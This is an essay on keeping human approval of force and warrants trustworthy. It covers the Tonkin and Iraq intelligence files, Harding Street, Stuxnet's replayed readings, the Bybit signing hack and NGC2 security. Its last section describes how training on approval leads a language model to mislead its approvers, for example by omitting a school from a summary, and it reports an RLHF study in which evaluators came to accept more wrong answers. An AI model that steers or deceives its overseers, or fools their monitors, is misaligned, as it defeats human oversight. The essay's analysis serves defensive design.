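Sharp found his confirmation in a translation that NSA issued about three hours after the shooting ended. It read like a North Vietnamese report on the battle and included the words "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met late that afternoon and settled on five reasons for believing the attack had happened. Two were disputed sightings of lights, two came from the translation, and the fifth was Sharp's own conclusion. Because Sharp had also relied on the translation, three of the five reasons depended on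 one document. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, quotes him telling a general in Washington by telephone that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far".

That document was badly wrong. San Miguel's linguists had written that the North Vietnamese had lost "two comrades", which NSA changed to two ships. NSA had also combined two separate messages. The one about the comrades probably concerned the dead and wounded of 2 August. The other described aircraft falling into the sea, which was probably how American flares looked from the coast. The North Vietnamese had filed the first message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the supposed battle was still going on, so it could hardly have reported the outcome. NSA left the filing time off the translation.

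Johnson's advisers also had no correction to the original warning. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the damaged boats were about to be towed. NSA did not withdraw the warning in response. After the strike order had gone out, it suggested instead that the attackers had come from another base, at Quang Khe. The boats there carried no torpedoes, and to reach the Maddox from the direction the radar showed, they would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed.

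Hanyok's best-known finding, that NSA withheld nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intelligence, describes what the agency did next. Between 5 and 7 August it issued a series of summaries, one of which claimed that the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnam had attacked. Part of the support came from fragments taken out of context. "Khoai had met the enemy" was rewritten from an order, issued some hours after the alleged battle, about what a torpedo boat must do when it met the enemy. A claim that enemy aircraft had shadowed the destroyers came from a merchant ship's report of two propeller planes, which were probably American. The summaries gave no references for these items, although NSA's practice required them.

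In October 1964 the agency compiled an official chronology. It used six of the 59 intelligence products relevant to the night of 4 August, and all six suggested hostile intent. It omitted the other 53, which included the reports on the salvage work. The chronology reproduced the Vietnamese text of almost every message it cited, but not of the message that had settled the decision to strike.

The chronology came too late to mislead Johnson in August, but it misled people who later tried to check the decision. McNamara and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee both worked from it in 1968, and NSA used it again for a Senate inquiry in 1975.

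The full story took 41 years to come out. Hanyok's article appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), the researcher Matthew Aid requested the article in April 2004 and went to *The New York Times* after learning that senior officials were trying to block its release. The newspaper reported this in October 2005, and the NSA published the article a month later, along with more than 140 other documents.

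### A skewed file without a conspiracy

Hanyok calls the summaries "deliberately skewed", though he found no forged intercepts, no collusion at all levels, and no memo ordering anyone to hide anything. He thinks the NSA staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever did not fit.

A crisis team of perhaps fewer than ten people had handled the traffic in shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. The team was unsure whether the crucial message referred to that night, but linked it to the battle because the times coincided, a decision Hanyok likens to a coin toss. He does not think fatigue explains the whole affair, since the selection went on for two months, and he found no evidence that the White House had pressed the analysts for a particular answer. But Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, recalled an instruction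 to give only the facts "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", because Johnson disliked uncertainty. When a leader is known to dislike uncertainty, staff can leave caveats out of a file without being asked to.

Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, answered in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack had taken place but denied that the agency had misled anyone. He wrote that it had distributed every intercept to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers, and that the chronology was an internal history with a very small readership. The agency might have discarded the missing Vietnamese text in a routine clear-out of raw intercepts, he suggested. He added that Johnson had heard about the doubt over "comrades", and that McNamara had told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

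Hanyok replied point by point. A friendly senator, Stuart Symington, had spoken the words about the deciding factor, and McNamara had only agreed with them, though McNamara did say that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. The timeline in a study the Joint Chiefs commissioned in 1965 shows that McNamara waited for Sharp, who made up his mind after the translation arrived. An August 1964 memorandum describes the chronology as a joint post-mortem with the Pentagon's own intelligence agency. The missing papers included numbered, finished reports, which the routine disposal of raw material would not have covered. Johnson's experts had told him that "two comrades" could mean two men or two boats, but the Vietnamese words are quite different, as anyone who had checked the original text could have told him.

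Hanyok has the stronger argument about the strike, because the telephone transcript and the timeline both date from 1964 or shortly after, while McNamara was defending himself four years later. Giles's claim about distribution is harder to dismiss, and Hanyok does not really answer it. If every contrary report did reach someone in Washington, which is possible, the case is more worrying for anyone designing an approval loop, because it shows that an agency can send out all the evidence and the approver can still decide on one bad page.

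### The Iraq estimate and its public version

In the autumn of 2002, Congress was debating whether to authorise a war against Iraq. At the request of several senators, the intelligence agencies wrote a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, a job that normally takes months. A public white paper followed on 4 October, three days after the estimate, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of the later Senate inquiry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets the two documents side by side:

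| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not for a nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
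| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons; no footnote |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable if Iraq is left unchecked; State Department's intelligence bureau dissents | Probable if Iraq is left unchecked |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq might try if the regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | Iraq can deliver agents, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

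Legislators could read the dissents in the classified version, but the public had only the unclassified wording in the right-hand column. The committee concluded that dropping the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments. It also noted that the dissenters were widely regarded as the leading experts on the points in dispute. A reader who saw only "some believe" could not tell that the dissenters included the Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear specialists, and the Air Force, which knew most about drones.

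The officer in charge of the white paper said he had told his staff to avoid "we" for reasons of style, because the paper might appear without a named author. The committee pointed out that a 1998 white paper on the same subject had conveyed doubt with phrases such as "Iraq probably". Other officials said that naming the agencies in dispute might give Iraq a cover story, that the tubes were for rockets. That concern was serious, but while it justified leaving the dispute out of a public document, it did not justify making the remaining sentences sound more certain.

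Some information was lost earlier, inside the classified estimate. Its summary stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a CIA analyst told the committee that "we assess" would have been more accurate and closer to the body of the text. A State Department analyst said that many readers never get past the summary. The phrase "most agencies" also obscured an even split among the four agencies that analysed every kind of source. Two thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme, and two thought they probably weren't. The majority came from counting two more agencies that mainly collect intelligence and do no analysis of that kind.

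Restoring every caveat would not have produced a correct picture of Iraq. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgments themselves overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The committee did not blame the rush for the fundamental errors.

The motive remains in dispute. Officials began drafting the white paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting and four months before anyone in Congress asked for the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats a July draft as part of the evidence that the American and British governments worked together to build public support for the war. But the final paper did take its key judgments from the estimate. The committee split by party on whether the White House had pressured analysts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits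 Panel*. Republicans stressed that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation. The dispute makes little difference to a reader of the file, since the same words were missing whichever side was right.

### Harding Street

A judge reviewing a police warrant is in a weaker position than Johnson or the Senate, because the whole file may be one officer's sworn statement. In January 2019 Gerald Goines, a narcotics officer in Houston, swore that an informant had bought heroin the day before at a house on Harding Street and had seen a handgun there. A municipal judge signed a warrant letting officers enter without knocking. In the gunfight that followed, police killed the couple who lived there, Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas, and four officers suffered gunshot wounds. Officers found small amounts of marijuana and cocaine, but no heroin.

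There had been no such purchase. Police had taken an interest in the house after a neighbour's emergency call, which was also false. The judge had a complete and plausible document, but it contained no evidence of the informant apart from Goines's word.

Investigators exposed the lie within about three weeks, mainly by asking Goines who the informant was and then questioning the informants he used, who all denied buying drugs at the house. Someone could have asked them before the raid, perhaps a supervisor from outside the squad if their names had to stay secret. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a false statement used to get a warrant, but only after the search, and it is doubtful that anyone would have looked for the informant if the couple had not died. In September 2024 a jury convicted Goines of murdering them, after his lawyers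 had conceded that he lied to get the warrant. He received a 60-year sentence.

### How to read a file for what is missing

These cases suggest a procedure that an approver or their clerk can follow before consenting. It takes time, so the approver should apply it to the claims that would change the decision if they were false.

The approver asks how many reports the agency holds on the request and how many of them the file uses. The Tonkin chronology used six out of 59, and the warning sign was that all six supported the same conclusion while the unused reports did not. The low count alone is not damning, because any summary leaves most things out. A list with one line for each unused report is usually enough to reveal such a difference. For the farmhouse, the list might include "informant, March: owner has sold up" and "daytime footage: children".

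The approver should then count how many separate origins the evidence has. McNamara's five reasons have only three, since a document and a man who had been persuaded by it are not independent. Agencies' votes are also not independent when some of the agencies have only adopted another's analysis.

**It helps to ask specifically for dissents.** A general request for "the intelligence" tends to bring in more evidence for the agencies' conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received about 15,000 pages in June 2003. In late October, its staff asked specifically for material that contradicted those conclusions. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on it and had found six more volumes supporting their case. The contrary material arrived at the end of that month.

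An approver with two hours per request cannot wait a month for contrary evidence, so it has to come with the file routinely. A useful question is "What do you hold that suggests this house is not a weapons store?", and the analyst should sign the answer. If the analyst signs "nothing", someone can later check whether that was true. The answer should also name anyone who disagrees and describe their expertise, even if the public version has to leave this out.

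**The approver should trace each important claim to its original source**, such as a message, photograph or witness, and compare the wording at every step in between. "We assess" may have become "is", or "comrades" may have become "ships". Dates and times need particular care because they can show that a report is about a different event. If the original is missing, the approver should treat the claim as unsupported until someone finds another way to verify it. For a drug purchase, the original sources are the informant, the payment record and the drugs.

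**A reviewer should find out who could have objected and whether they were heard.** In the Tonkin case, those people included Herrick, the pilots and the linguists at San Miguel. It helps to ask them about the final wording, since people who commented on an early draft may never have seen the final version. Silence is weak evidence of agreement. One State Department analyst told the Senate committee that he disagreed with the estimate's line on drones but had not joined the Air Force's footnote, which he blamed on the speed of the process.

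Being heard may not be enough either. Herrick's doubts got through, but one apparently decisive document outweighed them. He had also proposed checking first, with a search at daybreak, which would have delayed the strike by some hours. On 18 September 1964, two other destroyers in the same gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. This time the Joint Chiefs prepared a strike but also ordered a search. Hanyok recounts that the searchers found no debris or oil, and that Johnson did not retaliate. Politics may have influenced his decision, but the search at least gave him the chance to learn that there was nothing to retaliate for.

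The procedure's first step is weak because the number of reports held usually comes from the agency that wrote the file. A register kept by a different office and random audits of closed files would help, but both depend on the approver's screen showing the same list as the register.

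## Checking that the screen and its software can be trusted

Comparing a file with a register of reports works only if the screen shows what the file contains. McNamara and the Senate at least read the words that analysts had written for them. Software can make the display differ from the facts, or from the order that goes out, after the last honest person has handled the information. This has happened at an Iranian uranium plant and at a cryptocurrency exchange. Neither case involved approving the use of force, but in both, trained people with the power to stop the process watched a screen, saw nothing wrong and let the damage go ahead.

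### Twenty-one seconds of old readings

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control systems, studied the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks. One raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the other changed the speed of their rotors.

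Operators at Natanz monitored the plant on control-room screens, where a green dot stood for a running centrifuge and a grey dot for one that the protection system had isolated from the rest. During the pressure attack, the control room received a repeating loop of 21 seconds of real sensor readings recorded earlier. Any alarm software received the same loop, so the readings looked normal to both the operators and the software while the pressure rose. A few extra grey dots would not have worried anyone, because centrifuges broke so often that grey dots appear in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008.

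Such a loop repeats about 170 times an hour. Real instruments are noisy and hardly ever produce the same series of readings twice, so a program that looked for exact repeats could have detected the loop if it ran on a computer the attackers had not reached. A simple gauge on the pipe, not connected to the control system, would have been a better check.

Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed needed no forged readings. Many accounts, including Paul Marks's in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, say the loop hid the speed changes too, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. If the control room displayed rotor speeds at all, it kept showing the last values from before the attack, which looked right because the speed is normally constant. Displaying the age of each reading beside it could have exposed the problem. The staff could also have heard the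 change, since 164 centrifuges slowing from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then speeding up again make a noticeable noise, at least to someone without ear protectors.

Langner worked from the code, so he is the better authority on what the screens showed. But how much damage the attacks did can't be determined from the code. Marks writes that almost 1,000 centrifuges were destroyed, while Langner considers the outcome unclear, because nobody has published how many controllers were infected and the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had other causes.

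Marks also reports that a group of Iranian engineers fitted extra sensors directly to a machine and trained a model to recognise its normal behaviour, so that staff could shut it down even when the control room showed nothing wrong. The method detected attacks on a three-stage gas compressor. Sujeet Shenoi of the University of Tulsa, who calls a false display of this kind an "interface illusion", doubted that the method would work for thousands of centrifuges, because each machine differs slightly and wears with age, and so would need its own regularly updated model. He also asked how the engineers would defend the new sensors against an attacker who had compromised everything else. Anyone who adds a verification channel has to protect it from such an attacker, usually by keeping it off the network and away from the administrators of the system it checks.

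### Three signatures and one interface

The exchange, Dubai-based Bybit, held reserves in a "cold wallet", an account whose keys stay offline. At least three authorised people had to sign any transfer out of it, which on paper was a stricter approval process than most courts have. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to one of the exchange's own online wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the order they actually signed gave the thieves control of the cold wallet. Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion, and the FBI has blamed a group that works for the North Korean government.

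The thieves did not need to defeat the three-signature rule because they had altered the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's product that all the signers relied on. The interface worked normally for everyone else, and for Bybit too until there was a transfer from the cold wallet. A fourth signer would have looked at the same interface. The section on a second source of facts shows how little such additional checks help.

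Accounts of what the signers saw rest partly on inference. Rivas and his colleagues at the security firm NCC Group assume that the web page displayed the intended transfer. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped investigate the theft, gives the same account in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. But each signer held the signing key on a hardware wallet, a small separate device with its own screen, and according to Fierman they approved the order without verifying its full details there.

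The device would not have helped Bybit's signers much. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what it could have shown. Some models can't decode such an order, so the user has to sign without seeing what it contains. Better models list the contents, but mostly as long strings of characters that nobody can read. The most important difference between the real order and the false one was a single digit indicating the type of operation, and that January Bybit had knowingly approved an order with the same digit as the false one.

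Two other checks were more likely to stop the attack. If the device had translated the order into plain words, the signers would have read that they were about to replace the software controlling their wallet, when they meant to move money. A fixed rule could also have blocked any order from this wallet except a payment to Bybit's own addresses. Rivas and his colleagues think an internal service checking orders against set policies "may have prevented this attack".

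Bybit had an automatic safeguard, called the AI Risk Engine, that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that an order obtained by deception can look like ordinary business. A fixed rule applies regardless of how unusual an order looks.

### Signing the evidence at the sensor

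The first remedy protects the data on its way to the approver. A camera or other sensor holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short code, called a digital signature, from each recording. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the recording came from that camera and that not even a single pixel has been changed.

The sensor has to sign the time and a running number along with each reading, because an old reading keeps its valid signature when it is replayed. Signatures alone would not have stopped the loop of recorded readings at Natanz, but running numbers would have exposed it by going back to the first number in the recording when the loop repeated. In a stricter version, the approver's terminal challenges the sensor by sending it a random number, which the sensor has to include in its next signed reading, so nobody can have recorded that reading in advance.

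Numbering recordings in sequence also helps the panel detect some omissions. Suppose the drone over the farmhouse numbers its recordings from 1 to 480, and the panel receives 1 to 300 and 361 to 480. The panel can see that sixty are missing and ask for them. But if the drone never flew in the morning, the numbers will have no gap to show that morning footage is absent.

Most of what an approver reads has been processed by people or software since it left the sensor. The camera's signature doesn't cover a paragraph that summarises an hour of footage, because the summary is a new document. Each claim in the summary therefore needs a link to the signed original, and the analyst or program that wrote the summary should sign it too. A reviewer who doubts a sentence can then find out who wrote it and what source they used. NSA's 1964 translation would have failed this check because of its filing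 time, even without any other error.

A device separate from the display should check the footage's signatures. If the display program checks them and shows a green tick, anyone who alters the program can make it show the tick whatever the result. An office that doesn't answer to the curator should keep the list of valid public keys, because otherwise the curator could register his own key and sign whatever he liked.

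Even when all of this works, a signature proves only where a record came from, not whether it is true. Gerald Goines's signature on the statement about the house on Harding Street was genuine, but the statement was false. A genuine camera can film the wrong farmhouse, and a badly calibrated instrument will sign a wrong reading. Langner suspects that some pressure readings at Natanz were already wrong when they reached the main controllers. If so, signatures added there would have certified the error. Signing still helps a designer because, if every record on the screen is authentic, the remaining dangers are lies at the source, faulty instruments and a misleading selection of records.

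### Showing the order that will go out

The second remedy protects the decision on its way from the approver to the people who act on it. Engineers call the principle "what you see is what you sign". For the farmhouse, it could work as follows:

1. The main software writes the proposed order as a short record with fixed fields for the building, the kind of force, the permitted hours and the unit responsible.
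2. It sends the record to a small device on each panel member's desk. The device has its own screen and does nothing else.
3. The device turns the record into plain words with a fixed template, such as "Search one building, the farmhouse on Mill Lane, between 8 am and 6 pm on 3 March. No other buildings."
4. If the member consents, the device signs the same record that it has just displayed. It also signs a fingerprint of the evidence display, which is a code that would change if anything in the display changed.
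5. The raid team's equipment compares the signatures with the order it has received. If the order has acquired a neighbouring barn or a night-time entry in the meantime, the signatures don't match and the equipment rejects it.

The last step closes the gap between the request an approver sees and the broader order that may follow. Safe{Wallet}'s supplier added a similar check after the theft, and its service now rejects a proposal if the signature belongs to a different order. Based on Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, that check would probably have stopped that version of the attack. But they add that thieves who control a web page can change what it displays, so a check by the supplier's service doesn't replace a separate device.

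The fingerprint in step 4 covers only what the main software reports having shown, so altered software could draw something else on the screen. An auditor can test for this by occasionally photographing the screen without warning and comparing the photograph with the stored display.

**People approve an unreadable order without knowing what it says**, however secure the device is. Bybit's signers had a separate device and still could not tell what they were signing. Rivas and his colleagues trace this to the wallet's flexibility, which allowed almost any operation, including instructions nested inside other instructions. They argue that a wallet limited to ordinary payments could have shown its orders in readable form. In the same way, an order that can name only one building will always fit into one plain sentence, unlike an order for "the sites listed in annex C".

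Coordinates are hard to check because a wrong digit looks much like a right one. The device can draw the location on its own map, which an office other than the vendor should supply. It can also ask the approver to mark the farmhouse on the map before it reveals the location in the order. This makes a mismatch obvious and stops anyone from approving just by tapping "accept". The step might take a minute per request, which is manageable for a panel that handles four a day but impossible at 17 seconds per target. If the approval loop has no time for this step, it may be too fast for meaningful human review.

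### Limits that apply whatever the approver signs

The last safeguard before the order takes effect is a set of automatic limits, which are fixed rules about which orders the equipment will carry out. For raids, the rules might restrict each order to one building, make it expire after 48 hours, cap the number of operations per day and exclude any building on a list of schools and hospitals. The software needs no judgment to apply these rules, and they work even if every screen involved shows false information.

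The limits have to be enforced at a point nobody can bypass. Bybit's wallet accepted any order with enough valid signatures, no matter who sent it, so the thieves submitted the signed order to the network themselves. A check in the exchange's procedures would have come too late unless it acted before the last signature. In an approval loop, the corresponding point is the equipment that releases the weapon or the dispatcher who sends the team.

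Control over the rules is just as important. If the vendor or the approver's superior can raise the daily cap with a setting, the cap will soon rise once the loop is captured. Changing a rule could require consent from two separate offices and a delay of several days, with a faster process for tightening a rule than for loosening it. In some emergencies the limits will block an operation that should have gone ahead, and the commander will resent them. An override that requires a second person and leaves a record is a reasonable way to handle these cases, provided that people use it rarely, not every week.

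Limits reduce the damage from a false display, but they don't establish whether an operation is justified. A raid on the wrong farmhouse satisfies every rule in the list above. The owner of a wallet like Bybit's can list in advance nearly every address the wallet should ever pay, but no one can list in advance the houses that will hold weapons.

### When the buyer can't inspect the software

All these remedies require someone other than the vendor to know what the software does. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer wrote that the Army did not know this, at least for one important prototype.

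The prototype was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defence company, was building it under a $100 million contract with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. In a memo dated 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli told his colleagues: "We cannot control who sees what." He added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded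 that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access".

Chiulli also blamed the pace of the work, saying "there seems to be a rush" to add capabilities without real oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

The companies disputed the memo's relevance more than its contents. Anduril called it an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* quotes Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, describing the memo as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". He later told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that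 he thought only one application still had problems.

These replies are compatible with the memo. Palantir spoke for its own product, while Chiulli was assessing the whole platform and the applications it hosted. Prototypes often have flaws, and such reviews are meant to find them before soldiers depend on the system. The memo did not describe anyone exploiting the flaws or changing what a commander saw. But the assurances came from the vendors and the official responsible for the system, and the approver has no way to confirm them. The missing log is the most serious flaw for an approval loop, because if an insider with too much access had altered a display, investigators would have had no record of it.

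The Army has since moved ahead quickly. In June 2026 it chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the system's common data layer, the shared store of information that the applications use. Palantir remains a partner, and Lockheed will help put the layer into service (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). At the end of September Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with the first $162.8 million for extending the data layer to I Corps, a four-division formation focused on the Pacific (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). In October the Army awarded nine companies a further $93.6 million to build applications for the platform (Ceder 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

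Officials describe much stricter security than a year earlier. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports them saying that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. In one test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and isolated it automatically while staff investigated. The company has also run the system on more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyberattacks, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, they answer several of Chiulli's complaints, but they come from people with a stake in the programme.

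An Army evaluation lists a review of system vulnerabilities among the aims of future tests, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's two recommendations concern the timetable and the cost. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but has no detailed schedule. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands I Corps, has said that even the plan to equip his corps by the end of fiscal 2027 depends on resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

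NGC2 now hosts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and Anduril itself says that no single company should control every element of the Army's command system. But if forty applications read from one data layer, a fault in that layer can appear in all of them at once. The section on keeping checkers independent discusses whether buying from several vendors helps. A map drawn on a whiteboard is slow and crude, but the vendor can't change it. Some soldiers in the July exercise kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets because they were still learning to use the tablets.

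### How arms inspectors trust a machine the other side supplied

Arms-control specialists have worked for decades on a harder version of the Army's problem. Suppose two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead. A radiation detector could help confirm this, but its readings would also reveal design secrets. The inspected state, known as the host, therefore wants to supply or at least control the detector. The inspector then has to worry that the host has rigged it to report "warhead" for any object.

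Specialists divide the problem into *certification*, which assures the host that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets, and *authentication*, which assures the inspector that it measures what it should and reports the true result. An approver who depends on a vendor's display is in the inspector's position, and the vendor, which has trade secrets and classified code to protect, is in the host's.

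**Joint design** is part of the answer. Both sides agree on the drawings, parts and program before anyone builds the equipment, and they keep it simple enough for each side's engineers to understand fully. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed a detector this way to find out whether a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could both trust the result. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser took simplicity further with a device built around a 1970s processor of the kind used in early home computers. The chip's makers could hardly have foreseen its use in arms control, so they are unlikely to have hidden a switch in it for that purpose.

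The detector also contains an **information barrier**. Its electronics take the full, secret measurement, compare it with criteria that both sides have agreed, and show only a green or red light. This protects the host's secrets but makes the inspector more dependent on the machine, because she sees no data that she could cross-check. She can test the machine on a known radioactive source, but that isn't enough, because a rigged machine could work correctly until the real inspection, much as Bybit's interface worked normally until a particular transfer came up.

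Information barriers could also help check warrants. A judge usually can't learn an informant's name, but a system outside the police squad could compare the officer's statement with the payment register and answer only yes or no to whether the informant was paid for a purchase at that address on that date. For Harding Street, an accurate register would have produced a "no". A "yes" would show only that a record exists, so someone would still have to question an informant from time to time to check that the purchase took place.

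**Random selection** guards against a machine that works correctly only when tested. The host delivers several identical units. The inspector uses dice or another method the host can't predict to pick one for the real measurement, and takes the rest away to dismantle. She needs the spare units because the chosen one may hold secrets after the measurement, so she can't take it home.

Suppose that there are ten units, that the inspector uses one for the measurement and dismantles the other nine, and that dismantling always reveals tampering. If the host alters one unit, the plan succeeds only if she happens to choose that unit for the measurement, which has a probability of one in ten. If the host alters two or more, she always dismantles at least one of them and finds the tampering. The host's best plan is therefore to alter a single unit, but this fails 90 per cent of the time. It makes sense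 only if the host would gain more than nine times as much from success as it would lose from exposure.

Dismantling may not be that reliable. Suppose it reveals tampering in any given altered unit with probability d, independently of the others. A host that alters m of the ten units gets away with it if the inspector uses an altered one and misses the other m − 1, which has a probability of

(m/10) × (1 − d)^(m − 1).

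| Chance of finding tampering in an altered unit | Host's best number to alter | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 or 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 39% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

With this method, an inspector who misses half of all alterations is as well protected as one who finds them all, as long as she can pick at random from ten units. An inspector who finds only a tenth has much less protection, because the host can then risk altering nearly every unit. The table also assumes that each altered unit gives her a separate chance of finding an alteration. If all ten contain the same well-hidden flaw and she overlooks it in the first, she will probably overlook it in the rest.

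### Applying the method to an approval screen

The panel could buy its signing devices in the same way. For three members, it orders twelve devices, draws three at random and sends the other nine to a laboratory that doesn't work for the vendor. If dismantling always reveals tampering, a vendor who alters one device has a one in four chance of getting it to a member undetected. But to deceive a majority, the vendor has to alter two devices, and the chance that both are among the three drawn is one in 22. If the panel requires unanimity, the vendor has to alter three, and the chance falls to one in 220.

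If nine devices match one another, the laboratory knows only that nobody has altered just one of them. To detect a flaw that the vendor built into all of them, it needs the agreed design and the source code. It should compile the program itself and confirm that the result is identical to the program in the devices. If the vendor objects that the code is a trade secret, it can show the code to the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, or keep the secret parts in the main platform and out of the device, which only has to display a short record and sign it.

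After the draw, the devices need seals and a record of who has handled them, because anyone with physical access and simple tools could tamper with them. Software updates are a more common problem. If the vendor can send new code to the devices after the draw, they may no longer run the software that the laboratory examined. Each update therefore has to go through the same examination, and the devices should accept only updates signed by the laboratory.

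For a large platform, this conflicts with the need to fix flaws quickly. In October 2025 Garciga said that the Army might soon let the Palantir cloud service behind NGC2 get software updates faster, and many of the problems in Chiulli's memo were the kind that need fast repairs. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, told reporters that taking a finished platform apart for security scans would "take forever", according to Axios. He is probably right about a platform with 40 applications that change every few weeks. But a signing device with one screen, one template and a fixed set of orders may go years without an update, so a small laboratory can examine all of it.

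## Testing whether the recommending system steers its approver

A laboratory can take a signing device apart and confirm that it shows exactly what the main software wrote, but reading the code will not explain why a language model wrote one summary of the farmhouse file rather than another, because the model's behaviour comes from training. A system can learn in training to steer its approver even if nobody at the vendor wants it to.

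### When approval becomes the reward

Suppose the vendor wants to train the system on a score that ideally reflects whether each request met the legal standard. To find out, investigators would have to reopen every approved raid. After a refusal, nobody searches the house, so they often never learn whether the request met the standard. The panel's decisions arrive the same day and require no further investigation. The vendor therefore scores a proposal 1 if the panel approves it and 0 if the panel refuses it, and training makes the system more likely to produce proposals like those that scored 1.

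The model writes many summaries of similar files. Those that mention the school win approval 40 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those that happen to omit it, so training shifts the model towards omitting it. This can happen without any plan to deceive, and the engineers may notice only that the score is rising.

The score hides the problem because it adds up two very different things. If the panel approves a share h of the 300 lawful requests and a share f of the 700 unlawful ones, then

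approvals = 300h + 700f.

With h at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the panel approves 410 requests. If training raises f to 0.3 and changes nothing else, approvals rise to 480. The vendor could report a 17 per cent improvement, although all 70 extra approvals are unlawful.

### What training on approval did to evaluators

Developers commonly train language models with a method of this kind, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch. Their models were small and are now old.

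In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run tests of their own. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it changed what the evaluators accepted:

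| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approvals | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading; ratings of arguments in this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading; general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the change. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

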